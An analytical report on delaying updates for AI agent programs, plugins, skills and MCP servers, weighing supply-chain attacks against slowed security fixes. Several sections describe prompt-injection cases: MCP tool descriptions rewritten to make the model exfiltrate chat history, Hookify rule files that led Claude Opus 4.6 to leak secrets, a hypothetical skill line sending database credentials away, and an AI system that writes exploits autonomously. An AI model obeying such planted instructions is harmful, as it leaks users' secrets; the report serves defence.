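- *f*, the chance that the release fixes a hole that attackers can exploit
- *e*, the chance that somebody exploits that hole on this machine during the delay
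- the loss, *L*₁ from a compromised release and *L*₂ from an exploited hole

Waiting pays when

*c* × *a* × *L*₁ > *f* × *e* × *L*₂

If the two losses are about the same, for example because the attacker steals the same passwords either way, they cancel.

No good measurement of *c* exists. Dividing the 4,229 compromised versions in Santos-Grueiro's census by npm's roughly 25 million releases suggests that about one release in several thousand is compromised, though the two counts cover different periods.

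The best starting point for estimating *e* is *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones. That was equal to 1.4 percent of the CVEs (numbered public records of flaws) published in that period, which implies about 35,000 CVEs. Attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws, or 0.6 percent of the 35,000, within 31 days of publication, and about 116, or 0.3 percent, by the day of publication. The chance that attackers somewhere are using a given flaw during a three-day delay is therefore probably between 0.3 and 0.6 percent.

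The table applies the inequality to a coding agent that gets a new version every working day and to a small plugin that rarely needs a security fix. The delay is three days, and every input is an assumption.

| | Agent program | Rarely patched plugin |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, release is compromised | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| *a*, attacks the delay avoids | 85% | 60% |
| *f*, release fixes an exploitable hole | 5% | 0.5% |
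| *e*, exploitation during the delay | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk that waiting removes, *c* × *a* | 17 in 100,000 | 30 in 100,000 |
| Risk that waiting adds, *f* × *e* | 25 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| Better policy | Update at once | Wait |

The agent has about 250 releases a year, so its inputs work out to a dozen security fixes and a 5 percent chance of one compromised release over the year. The plugin has a higher *c* because a lone author may guard their account less carefully, and a lower *a* because fewer people check the plugin.

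The plugin's result is robust, since waiting is safer until *e* exceeds 6 percent. The agent's result is fragile because it reverses if *e* falls below 0.34 percent. The 0.5 percent estimate is pessimistic for a laptop, because it treats any flaw that attackers use anywhere as if they used it against everyone. If they reach one vulnerable machine in ten, the risk that waiting adds falls to 2.5 in 100,000, and the developer should wait. Updating immediately is safer for an agent that runs as a service open to the internet, because attackers scan for such services in bulk. With *e* at 10 percent, waiting would add about 30 times as much risk as it removes.

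Vishal Agarwal, the chief technology officer of Averlo, takes a similar view in the ReversingLabs article. Agarwal sees a structural conflict between patching fast and pinning tightly, and would resolve it case by case, based on what each dependency can access and how much damage a compromise would do.

The inequality can also be used to compare delays of different lengths. If *a* is 80 percent at one day and 90 percent at seven, as in the earlier central guesses, the agent's user gains only 2 in 100,000 by waiting the six extra days. That gain would be canceled if *e* rose by 0.04 percentage points over those days. A one-day delay is therefore much easier to defend than a week for software that gets security fixes every month.

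### How soon attackers use a published fix

Security researchers call a flaw an n-day when a fix exists but some machines haven't installed it. To find one, an attacker had to compare two versions of a program and recognise which change mattered. This used to be skilled, tedious work, but AI now does much of it.

Google's threat researchers described the clearest case on 16 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026), they found an exposed server running a system Google calls exploit_agent. The system used several language models to compare popular website software before and after each security fix, write an attack, and launch it at sites still running the old version, without a person approving the steps. The server held data stolen from victims. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* adds that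 Google did not show that every attack the system wrote had worked, or that every stage of each break-in was automatic.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same ability under controlled conditions. It gave AI agents 100 pairs of compiled programs, one version with a real flaw and one with the fix, but no source code or description of the flaw. An agent recovered a flaw if it produced an input that triggered the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. It exploited a flaw if it broke into a running copy of the old version and read a secret file. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, recovered 88 of the flaws and exploited 20.

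The researchers also ran Codex on 20 of the tasks without the fixed version. It exploited two of them, compared with five when it had the fixed version. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that a patch helps attackers. When the researchers then turned on the standard protections that compilers add to programs, Codex could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had broken into before.

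Working out what a security fix repaired is also harder with a compiled program than with an agent plugin. A plugin is mostly readable text and scripts, and one kept in a git repository comes with a line-by-line record of every change.

Four attacks from 2026 show how the timing varies. The last column covers delays of two hours, one day, three days and seven days, assuming the fix came out with the public notice.

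| Software | Time to first known attack | Longest delay that would have ended in time |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language for websites | 19 minutes | None |
| WordPress's core program | 90 minutes | None |
| Langflow, a tool for building AI agents | About 20 hours | 2 hours |
| PaperCut, which manages office printers | More than 4 days | 3 days |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) is the source of the PHP figure. It also reports that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before anyone published them, so even people who updated instantly were late.

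Langflow is the closest example to an agent program. On 17 March GitHub published an advisory for a flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed Langflow server with a single request. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes decoy servers that the security company set up within hours. The first attack reached them at 16:04 on 18 March, just under 20 hours after the advisory. No exploit code was public, but the advisory named the vulnerable address and explained how the flaw worked in enough detail for attackers to write their own. About five hours after that first attack, one attacker was collecting passwords and access keys from the server's settings. Stolen keys like these can let an attacker publish compromised releases of other software.

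In the PaperCut case, the attacker started building tools four days after the advisory and broke into the first victim's system less than four hours later. The security company GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised installations. A three-day rule would have allowed the fix a day before the attack began, while a seven-day rule would have left the hole open for the attack's first three days.

People chose these cases because they were fast, and the published averages have a similar bias. The Zero Day Clock, which tracks the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation, estimates that the average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, so attackers typically struck before a patch existed. Garrity gives a median of 80 days for early 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The three figures differ so much because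 they cover different flaws and count from different events, but all leave out the flaws that attackers never used, about 98 or 99 in every 100.

Attackers now often start attacking the flaws they want to use before any delay ends. But the number of flaws they exploit within a month has hardly changed, although the number of published flaws has grown sharply. Garrity's counts for comparable half-year groups are 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in the first half of 2026. So far, AI has mainly shortened the time available for urgent fixes. It hasn't made most fixes urgent, though exploit_agent and its successors may change that.

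Official advice has moved towards faster patching. Garrity describes a 2026 directive from the US agency CISA that recommends patching the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. A client with a three-day release-age rule would spend all of that time waiting to install the fix.

### What the WordPress.org hold did to security fixes

WordPress plugins are the best place to study the harm from delaying security fixes, because attackers target them heavily. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in website content management systems, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Rafaela measured how WordPress.org's hold affected fixes, first when it lasted 24 hours and then when it lasted six.

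Patchstack tracked 114 releases and found that people could download new versions almost as soon as developers marked them as ready. WordPress.org's update system started offering those versions to sites a median of 24.4 hours later.

Security fixes for published CVEs waited as long as routine releases, both before and after the hold became shorter. Over 17 days, 81 such fixes went through the hold, 49 of them under the longer wait. They covered 79 plugins with a combined 9.9 million installs. Thirty of the fixes were for flaws with a severity of at least 7 out of 10, and nine of those flaws scored 9 or more.

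The WordPress.org page for AcyMailing, a newsletter plugin, displayed version 10.11.1, which fixed a flaw that let strangers tamper with a site's database queries. The update system still offered the vulnerable 10.11.0, so the site owner's dashboard didn't show that the plugin needed updating. Meanwhile, an attacker could download both versions and compare them to find the flaw.

Patchstack argues that a six-hour hold is no better because attackers move quickly. It gives a median of five hours before mass exploitation begins for heavily exploited flaws, and it recorded attacks on WordPress's core program 90 minutes after the fixed version came out. Core updates don't go through the hold, but Rafaela argues that attackers would move as fast against a plugin.

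The argument supports a weaker claim than the headline, and Rafaela ends by calling six hours an improvement. A shorter hold helps whenever the first attack comes between about seven and 24 hours after the fix, as it did with Langflow. The five-hour figure also applies only to heavily exploited flaws, and sites would often miss a five-hour deadline even without a hold. A site that checks for updates every 12 hours finds a new release after six hours on average, and only about 42 percent would find it within five. The six-hour hold roughly doubles the average lag, to about 13 hours, and the 24-hour hold raised it to about 30.

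Patchstack looked for attacks on the flaws whose fixes were held back between 7 July and the end of the month and found none. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since at the average rate for all CVEs, only about 0.5 of 81 flaws would be expected to be exploited in a month. The expected number is higher for WordPress plugins, but still too small for a count of zero to mean much.

Patchstack sells protection for unpatched sites, so slower updates are good for its business, and its article ends by offering hosting companies 30 days of free protection for their customers. However, the article's timings are specific enough for others to check. Patchstack also asks WordPress.org to exempt confirmed security fixes or review them first, which would reduce demand for its product.

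### Letting urgent fixes skip the wait

An urgent-fix exemption lets a security update bypass the release-age rule. This reduces *f* in the inequality, because most of the releases that still wait fix nothing dangerous. The tool normally relies on advisories to recognise a security fix.

Dependabot's three-day wait applies only to routine version updates. Security updates respond to a published advisory about a version the project already uses, and GitHub opens them immediately. When the project uses pnpm or Yarn, Dependabot also sets the package manager's delay to zero for a security update, because the project's configuration would otherwise block the fix. The fix usually still has to wait for a person to merge it.

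Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lets a project set a delay such as seven days before it installs new releases, though the default is none. The client waives the delay for a library if the version in the project's lock file has a security advisory against it. Meadows-Jönsson (2026), in *Hex v2.5 released*, calls this exemption a "deliberate escape hatch", meant to keep users from being stuck on a version known to be unsafe while they wait. Suppose a project with a seven-day delay has locked version 1.4.0 of a library, somebody publishes an advisory against 1.4.0, and the fixed version 1.4.1 came out yesterday. The developer's next update installs 1.4.1 without waiting.

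According to Hex's *Dependency security*, the exemption covers the direct dependencies of the locked version as well as the vulnerable package, because the fixed release may need newer versions of them. A delay that an organisation sets for all its projects still applies. If that delay is 14 days, the project stays on the vulnerable version for up to two weeks unless an administrator adds an exception for the fix.

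npm has no such mechanism, only its exclusion list.

An exemption would change the result for the agent program. If 80 percent of its security fixes have an advisory in time and 10 percent of attackers manage to use the exemption, the risk that waiting adds drops from 25 to 5 in 100,000, while the risk it removes drops only from 17 to about 15. Waiting then becomes the better policy, even with the pessimistic value of *e*.

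The exemption helps only if the advisory comes out before the delay ends. If developers publish the fix on Monday and the advisory on Thursday, a client with a three-day delay gets the fix no earlier than it would have without the exemption. Meanwhile, attackers can find the hole without the advisory by comparing the old and new versions. In the WordPress core case, attacks began three hours after developers saved the fix to the public code. The exemption works best when the fix and the advisory come out together, which small projects may not manage.

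### Passing off a bad release as a fix

Exempting security fixes from the waiting period gives attackers a reason to disguise a compromised release as an urgent fix. People already fall for this kind of trick, as the axios maintainer did with a fake update.

Woodruff answered this worry in a follow-up post in December 2025, arguing that a release presented as a security fix draws attention, so an attack hidden in it is discovered sooner. The growth of patch comparison since then has strengthened this argument for popular software. Security companies and criminals now examine each security release within hours to find out what it changed, and code that steals credentials would stand out among the changes.

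But a shorter window protects only the people who wait, not those using an exempted client. If a tool accepts a false fix at once, its user gains nothing when the registry withdraws the release after one hour instead of ten. The reply is also weaker for a plugin with 200 users, whose security fixes might go unread.

So the exemption has to be hard to trigger, which depends on who decides that a release is a fix. The worst choice would be to let the publisher decide, for example by putting a "security" tag in the release notes, because anyone who steals the publishing password can add that tag too. Dependabot and Hex use advisories instead, so an attacker who has only a publishing password would also have to get a false advisory accepted.

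The first version of Hex's exemption, as Meadows-Jönsson described it in June 2026, also lifted the delay when the locked version had been retired, meaning that the package's maintainers had attached a warning to it. An attacker with a maintainer's account could have retired the good version and published a bad one, which everyone on the old version could then have installed without the delay. Hex's current documentation mentions only advisories as a reason to lift the delay.

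A real advisory can help an attacker too. In the example above, an attacker who controls the library's account could publish a harmful 1.4.2 while many projects are still on 1.4.0. Hex has suspended the delay for the whole package, so an update would normally pick 1.4.2, the newest version in range, rather than 1.4.1, which contains the fix. Attackers could do the same with the library's direct dependencies. They would have to act at the right moment, but advisories are public, so they could wait for one.

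The tool could make this harder by exempting only the exact version that the advisory names as the fix, so that 1.4.2 still waits. It could also shorten the delay for fixes instead of dropping it. A four-hour wait would have outlasted roughly half of the compromised releases that Santos-Grueiro timed, and the Langflow fix would still have arrived well before the first attack. Both changes are better than VS Code's exclusion of trusted publishers, which skips the wait for every release, urgent or not.

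### Advisories for agents and their plugins

Agent programs do need security fixes, and their developers rely on automatic updates to deliver them. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* includes four separate flaws in Claude Code from 2025:

- The list of commands that Claude Code treated as safe was too broad, so an attacker could have it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user.
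- A check on which folders Claude Code could open compared only the beginning of the folder's name, so permission for `/work/shop` could also cover `/work/shop-private`.
- An error in how it read the `echo` command let other commands run without the user's approval.
- The extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors accepted connections from any web page the developer visited.

According to the advisory for each of the first three, users on standard automatic updates have already received the fix. Anthropic went further with the `echo` flaw and forced people off versions older than 1.0.24. Anyone who had turned off automatic updates, or had installed Claude Code through a package manager that leaves updates to the user, had to find out about the fix and install it.

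Unlike the Langflow flaw, the first three can be exploited only if an attacker gets text in front of the agent, for instance in a web page or a repository that it reads. That keeps *e* low for any one developer, but it also means that attacks leave few traces, so databases like VulnCheck's probably undercount them. VulnCheck's list for early 2026 includes 28 exploited flaws in AI systems, and the kinds of product Garrity names are mostly shared services, such as model gateways and workflow tools.

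These advisories pose a problem for exemptions. If users had already "received this fix automatically" when an advisory was published, a client that waited for the advisory before lifting its delay would have stayed vulnerable in the meantime. Publishing after the release makes sense when nearly everyone updates at once, because most machines are safe before attackers learn the details. It would work less well if many users delayed updates, and Anthropic would then have to choose between telling those users' tools about the fix and keeping attackers uninformed for longer.

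Advisories also need a name for the affected software that a tool can look up. Claude Code has one because Anthropic publishes it on npm. The flaw in the editor extensions is listed under that npm name, so a program that looked up the VS Code extension by its marketplace name could miss it.

Security fixes for plugins are harder to exempt from the wait. There is little sign that agent marketplaces publish advisories in a form that software could use to grant an exemption. MCP servers on npm or PyPI can have advisories like any other package there, and so can plugins distributed as npm packages. But a plugin from a git repository, a folder or a zip file has no registry name to attach an advisory to. Its author can describe a fix in the release notes, but software can't reliably tell that description from an attacker's false one.

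Outside companies could fill the gap, as they largely did for WordPress plugins when Patchstack, Wordfence, WPScan and others began assigning CVEs in large numbers. Rafaela could sort held releases into fixes and routine updates only because those records existed. A marketplace for agents could start more simply, by adding a catalogue field that lists which versions of a plugin have a known flaw and which version fixes it, as long as the marketplace, not the plugin's author, controls the field.

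Until then, people who delay plugin updates have to watch for fixes themselves. If a plugin rarely needs fixes, the worked example suggests that they lose little by waiting. But users of plugins that open a port to the network or handle text from strangers would do better to check the plugin's repository every few days and install a fix by hand after reading what changed.

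## Which conditions carry over from packages to agents

A release-age rule only compares a date with the current time. It protects people who install npm packages because npm provides other guarantees, such as preventing publishers from changing a version after its release. Skills, remote MCP servers and plugins kept in git often lack those guarantees, so the same delay can end up measuring the age of something other than what the agent runs.

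### Seven conditions

A delay protects the people who wait if:

1. the content of a version stays the same after publication
2. the publication date comes from the registry, or from somebody else the attacker doesn't control
3. the harm, or some sign of it, appears before the delay ends
4. somebody is looking for it, whether a scanner, a maintainer or an early user
5. clients can't install a version after the registry withdraws it
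6. the rule covers every route by which the software arrives
7. urgent security fixes can skip the wait.

Fixed content and a true date matter most, because the rule measures nothing useful without them. Let *p* be the publication time that the client reads and *q* the time when somebody last changed the content. The client checks that *t* − *p* ≥ *A*, but scanners and early users have had only *t* − *q* to examine the current content. On npm, *p* and *q* are the same. Suppose a directory lists a skill on 1 November and the skill's author rewrites a paragraph at 09:00 on 20 November. A client that installs the skill at noon that day treats it as 19 days old, although the new paragraph has been public for only three hours.

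### Where most conditions hold

Local MCP servers, the packages an agent installs, and some copies of the agent program come from npm or PyPI, so most of the guarantees for packages also apply to them.

| Condition | Agent program | Local MCP servers | Packages the agent installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content stays the same | Yes on npm; elsewhere it depends on the vendor | Yes for registry packages; no for bundles at a web address | Yes; publishers can't replace a released file |
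| Date is reliable | Yes on npm; the vendor dates its own downloads | Yes; the registry sets it | Yes; the registry sets it |
| Harm shows in time | Usually; Cline's bad release lasted 8 hours, Amazon Q's up to a week | Mixed; dforge-mcp's lasted 36 minutes, postmark-mcp's 8 days | Usually; most bad releases are gone within a day |
| Somebody looks | Yes; these programs have many users | Sometimes; many servers have few users | Yes for popular packages |
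| Withdrawal works | Usually; Cline deprecated its bad release without removing it | Yes, at the registry | Yes, at the registry |
| Rule covers every route | No; npm's delay doesn't affect the vendor's installer | Partly; `npx` and `uvx` need separate settings | Partly; the agent can override the setting |
| Urgent fixes can pass | Partly; advisories may come after the fix | Partly; npm has no automatic exemption | Partly; it depends on the package manager |

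The main weakness of release-age rules for packages is that some installs bypass them. Rivera (2026), in *A Cooldown Is Not a Sourcing Strategy*, argues that a delay in npm's configuration file doesn't apply when an agent suggests an install mid-session and a developer runs it to get unstuck. That is true of a delay set in one project, but a delay in the user's own npm configuration applies in every folder unless someone overrides it.

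Rivera writes for ActiveState, which sells access to a catalogue of vetted packages, and thinks companies should check where a package came from instead of how old it is. A catalogue closes the gap if every install has to go through it, as with a package proxy. But checking the origin isn't a substitute for waiting, since the harmful release of dforge-mcp had valid provenance.

### Where most conditions fail

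| Condition | Marketplace plugins kept in git | Skills | Remote MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content stays the same | Only if the marketplace pins a commit hash | No; the author can change the branch at any time | No; the operator can change the server at any time |
| Date is reliable | No; whoever makes a commit sets its date | No; the listing may be older than the text | No; there is no release to date |
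| Harm shows in time | Unknown; nobody has timed a clear case | Not reliably; the Paperclip copies lasted 22 days | Unknown; outsiders can't see the code |
| Somebody looks | Depends on the marketplace; some review updates | Rarely; several directories don't scan | Rarely; scanners have no copy to examine |
| Withdrawal works | Partly; the repository can outlast the listing | Partly; the listing and the files are often in different places | Partly; only the operator can repair the server |
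| Rule covers every route | No; Claude Code documents no release-age setting | No; people copy skills by hand | No; the client installs nothing |
| Urgent fixes can pass | No; software can't reliably tell a fix from a routine change | No, for the same reason | Yes; the operator's fix applies to everyone at once |

Plugins that a marketplace distributes as npm packages belong with the packages in the first table, because npm keeps the content of each published version unchanged and records its release date. The remote server passes the test for urgent fixes only because all its changes, including harmful ones, take effect without delay.

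### Branches, tags and catalogues

A marketplace can refer to a plugin in git by a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Anyone who controls the repository can change what a branch or tag points to, so only the hash fixes the content.

A plugin branch called `stable` can be less safe than its name implies. Anthropic suggests that owners who want to offer a cautious and a fast version of their plugins set up two marketplaces, one that lists each plugin at a `stable` branch and one that lists it at `latest`. A company can then assign each group of staff to one of them. This protects the cautious group from the author's untested work, but an attacker with the author's password could push a harmful commit straight to `stable`. If the plugin doesn't declare a version number, Claude Code uses the commit hash as its version and treats the new commit as an update.

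Pinning every plugin to a commit hash still leaves users exposed to changes in the catalogue that lists the plugins, because a user can tie a catalogue to a branch or a tag but not to a commit. If a catalogue lists ten plugins, each with its full hash, an attacker who takes over its repository can replace all ten hashes in one edit, and users with automatic updates receive the new plugins after the next refresh. A release-age rule for plugins therefore has to count from the day the catalogue changed, not from the date of the commit it now names. Otherwise the attacker could choose an old commit with a known security hole, and it would pass any delay.

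When a plugin comes from a local command, the user's approval can cover too little because it applies to the command and not to the plugin's content. The catalogue gives a command, such as `my-tool claude-plugin-path`, that prints the location of a folder containing the plugin. Claude Code shows the user the exact command and runs it only after the user accepts. If the marketplace owner later edits the command, Claude Code does not run the new one until the user accepts it. But Claude Code reruns the accepted command once per session, and if the plugin's content has changed, it installs the result as a new version and can reload it in the current session.

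By approving one short command, the user has approved every plugin the tool will ever produce. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the tool is already on the machine and could do harm without a plugin. The delay should apply to updates of the tool. But Claude Code already hashes the folder by default, so it could easily hold a changed plugin for a few days too.

### Remote MCP servers

When an agent connects to an MCP server, it asks for a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description for the model to read, and a schema that sets out what input the tool accepts. The server can return a different list next time. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server earns trust and then turns harmful, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, gives five common forms:

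- The operator replaces a harmless description after a security review.
- The server's address starts to lead to a machine the attacker controls.
- The code gains a backdoor while the tools look the same.
- One of the server's own dependencies turns malicious.
- Many small changes add up to a harmful tool, though none looks alarming alone.

*MCP-38* also states that clients in early 2026 did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. The security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated the risk with a test server that offered a tool returning a random fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server changed the tool's description to tell the model to send any WhatsApp message to another phone number and include the chat history. The new text changed how the agent used a different server, so the fact tool itself never had to do anything harmful.

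The Model Context Protocol's design favours quick changes. According to its *Caching* (2026) specification, a server must send a lifetime with its tool list. In the specification's example, the lifetime is 300,000 milliseconds, so the client can reuse the list for five minutes and should fetch a new one when it next needs the tools after that. The specification calls the lifetime "a freshness hint, not a guarantee". The server may change its tools sooner and can notify the client, which then immediately treats its stored copy as out of date.

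Refreshing the tool list makes sense for efficiency, since an agent with an outdated list would call tools that no longer exist. But a client that kept an old list for three days would go against the recommendation, and the caching rules don't include a date to count from. The server also sets the cache lifetime, so a hostile operator could set it to zero.

Tools change often enough that users would soon tire of a warning at every change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and dropped another 22.1 percent. The share of remote servers that still worked also fell, from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in about three months.

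A registry doesn't record the full history of these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 successive version changes across 8,900 servers. It could check only each server's description, package names and remote address, which are all the registry keeps for each version. The registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so a rewritten tool leaves no trace there. The closest visible sign of a rug pull was a server that kept its name while its address moved to another host.

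Even a local server with a fixed version can start to behave differently, because it may pass on data from elsewhere. *ProbeID* (2026) ran 18 servers on an isolated machine and sent each tool the same test requests three times to learn how much its answers normally varied, then repeated the requests a day later. Of the 59 tools, 12 gave different answers, but only 4 had changed by more than their usual variation. Three of those 4 belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change from day to day.

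Such tests can catch a server that changes for everybody, but they would miss one that changes only for certain requests or only for a customer whose data the operator wants. The sample is also too small, and a day too short, to show how often harmless servers change.

Waiting is also more disruptive with a remote server. A machine that delays a package update keeps running the old version, but a remote server's old version is usually gone once the operator replaces it. A client that refuses the new tool definitions must either go without the tools or call the new server with the old definitions and hope it still accepts them. If a developer uses ten remote tools that each change once every 60 days, and the client blocks a changed tool for three days, each tool is unavailable 5 percent of the time. At least one is unavailable about 40 percent of the time, which few developers would tolerate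 for long.

### What a plugin loads after installation

An old, unchanged plugin can still bring in new code, though Claude Code usually avoids this. According to Anthropic, it installs a plugin's Node.js packages only if the plugin includes a supported lock file. It then installs exactly the versions in that file, without running their install scripts, so a plugin unchanged for a year gets packages that are at least a year old.

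The exception comes from a workaround in the same Anthropic documentation, which shows plugin authors how to write a session-start hook that installs packages the automatic install can't handle. The example checks whether `package.json`, the plugin's list of packages, has changed, copies it to a data folder and runs `npm install` there. `package.json` contains version ranges, and the hook doesn't copy the lock file, so on a new laptop npm would choose the newest version in each range. A plugin pinned to a year-old commit could therefore install a package published that morning. A delay in the developer's own npm configuration would prevent this, unless the hook's command sets the delay to zero.

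Plugins can load new instructions too. Red Hat describes a weakness that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the project's folder and passed their text to the model through a trusted channel. An attacker could therefore plant a file in a repository and influence the agent of any Hookify user who opened that repository. The researchers wrote five malicious rules that looked like ordinary project conventions, and all five made Claude Opus 4.6 leak secrets from the machine.

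Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, because users have to confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code works in it. This is partly reasonable, since a developer who trusts a repository will often also run its code. But many people would open an unfamiliar repository just to ask an agent what it does. No release-age rule could help them, because the plugin might have been on the machine for a year while the attacker wrote the instructions that day.

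### Payloads that outlast the delay

A dormant payload is the simplest way to defeat a delay. If harmful code does nothing for *D* days after publication and somebody notices it *w* days after it starts, the exposure window is *D* + *w* days, and a delay of *A* days helps only if *A* is longer than that. An attacker who knows that most clients wait three days can keep the payload dormant for four. Datadog expects patient attackers to do this as more clients adopt delays, and Rivera predicts that it will become their normal behaviour.

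Keeping a payload dormant for a long time has drawbacks for the attacker, because scanners have more time to find it and the next update may remove it. If somebody uses a stolen token to publish one bad version of an agent program, the developers' next genuine release usually replaces it. Claude Code can get several releases in a week, so a payload that stayed dormant for a month would survive mainly on machines that had stopped updating, unless it had first copied itself elsewhere. In a plugin that changes twice a year, the same payload would probably still be installed after a month.

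Dormancy also gives defenders time to remove a payload before it does harm. Suppose a payload is due to start on day ten and a scanner finds it on day five. Users who waited three days already have it, but removing it before day ten prevents all the damage. In such cases, automatic removal, which VS Code has for extensions and npm doesn't have for packages, does more good than waiting another few days.

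The best-known slow attack is the one on XZ Utils. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful improvements. Other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed the project to bring in new help, and by 2023 Jia Tan could publish releases. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor, as did 5.6.1, released on 9 March.

Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked it was in the release archives but not in the public source code, and it added the backdoor only to packages built for certain Linux systems. On those systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded the altered library, and the backdoor responded only to connections made with the attacker's private key. Everyone else could still log in, but it took about half a second longer. Andres Freund, an engineer at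 Microsoft, investigated the delay and reported the backdoor on 29 March.

Most of the seven conditions held for the xz backdoor. The compromised versions didn't change after release, their dates were genuine, and Linux distributions withdrew them quickly once they learned of the backdoor. But it caused almost no visible symptoms, and the source code that reviewers read didn't contain the whole attack. Version 5.6.0 was 34 days old when Freund reported the backdoor and 5.6.1 was 20 days old, so a two-week delay would have let both through.

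A much longer delay did keep the backdoor out of the stable versions of Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which adopt new versions of their components slowly and add security fixes to the old ones. The attackers evidently saw the delay as a problem. In the week before the discovery, one account asked Debian to take version 5.6.1, and Jia Tan made a similar request to Ubuntu.

An individual user can't easily copy this approach, because it depends on a team that keeps old versions safe for years. A developer who set a 60-day delay on every package would have avoided the XZ Utils backdoor but would also have received security fixes two months late.

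### Instructions that act only in certain contexts

Agents may make dormant attacks easier. Code that delays an attack has to include a condition, such as a check on the date, which a scanner can look for. Instructions in a skill can stay dormant without one, because the agent reads them in full only when a task matches the skill's description, and it opens any further documents only when it needs them.

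For example, a harmful update to the web shop's database skill could instruct the agent, before deploying to the live site, to send the connection settings to a support address for checking. On a test machine that never deploys anything, this instruction would have no effect. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* points out that language models have turned Markdown, the plain text format of most skills, into an executable file format.

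However, the backdoor in XZ Utils was in binary files that few people could read, while the sentence about the support address is in plain English in a file that might be two pages long. A reviewer who reads the whole file and knows what the skill is for would probably question it. The attacker also depends on the model, which may refuse or ignore the instruction and might react differently after its next update.

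There is little evidence on this. The closest case is the Paperclip look-alike skills, whose harmful text was in a setup document that agents opened only when they needed to install the tool. It lasted 22 days, but the skills were also in a place where few people were looking, so it's unclear whether the text's location or the lack of scrutiny mattered more. The malware in the MemOS plugin ran whenever the agent recalled a memory, but it was ordinary code, and Socket reported it within hours.

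There seems to be no documented case of an attacker timing an agent's instructions to outlast a release-age rule, and no published measurement of how long conditional instructions go unnoticed compared with malicious code. It is plausible but unproven that agents make it easier for an attack to stay dormant. The lack of known cases isn't reassuring, because an instruction that nobody has triggered yet wouldn't appear in any list of known attacks.

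### Hashes for tools and plugins

Several people have built or proposed ways to pin the content of an MCP tool so that a client notices when it changes. One is mcpseal, a free command-line program that works without server support. It starts each server configured for the user's agent, hashes every tool's name, description and input schema, and writes the hashes to a lock file. After that, the servers start through mcpseal, which blocks execution if a tool no longer matches its hash.

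*hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project by jkelly-dev1, tested which parts of a tool definition a client has to hash. Pinning only the text shown in the approval dialog caught one case in eight. An attacker can put instructions in parts that people seldom see, such as the description of an input field, and the model reads those too.

Other schemes ask the server's developer to take part:

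- *ETDI* (2025) has developers sign each tool definition, including a version number and a list of permissions. A client checks the signature, and a changed definition needs a new version and the user's fresh approval.
- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signatures for tool definitions and for every message between client and server. It is an Internet-Draft, an early document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards.
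- SEP-1766, a proposal to change the protocol itself, would make servers publish a SHA-256 hash of every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) records that it was still open on 1 May 2026.

MCP Hangar, which makes software for controlling MCP servers, decided to build support for SEP-1766 without waiting for a decision on the proposal. It has an administrator approve each hash, and it rejected the easier option of trusting the first hash it saw. That is sensible, because a hash shows only that a tool hasn't changed since approval, so a tool that was harmful from the start would still match. Signing has the same weakness as it does for packages, since an attacker who takes over the developer's account may also be able to sign.

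These schemes mainly protect the tool's definition, not the code behind it. They would have missed postmark-mcp, where the change was in the code that sent the mail. A user running a local server can close that gap by also pinning the package version and its dependencies. Users can't check the code on a remote server, so running the server locally is better when both options are available.

Users also need to repeat the check for all their servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past misses changes in others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and rechecking every server at regular intervals.

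### A date that somebody else records

Once content has a hash, a marketplace can record when it first saw that hash, and clients can count the delay from then. The author's commit dates no longer matter, and a moved tag or an edited branch produces a new hash, which starts a new delay.

The marketplace is a better place to keep this record than each user's machine. On a new laptop every plugin would appear for the first time that day, so a seven-day rule based on local records would block all of them for a week. For remote servers, a registry could keep a similar record of tool definitions by fetching them every hour, although it would record only what the server sent it.

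### A delay in the agent's own installer

Claude Code already has much of what it would need to delay plugins. It can tell that a plugin has changed, and after an update it keeps the previous version on disk for about 14 days, so that open sessions can continue to use it. A release-age rule could work as follows:

1. Claude Code refreshes the catalogue and finds a new hash for a plugin.
2. It reads the time when the marketplace first recorded that hash.
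3. It keeps running the installed version until the new one is old enough.
4. It fetches the catalogue again, checks that the marketplace hasn't withdrawn the new version, and installs exactly that hash.

The last step needs a change to the catalogue. An entry now names only one version of a plugin, so when a hash disappears, a client can't tell whether the marketplace withdrew that version or the author released a newer one. If the client restarted the wait whenever the hash changed, a plugin that changes every day would never complete a three-day delay. A marketplace would have to list past versions with their dates and mark the withdrawn ones, as npm and PyPI do for packages. It could also mark versions that fix a known flaw, and the installer could let those through sooner.

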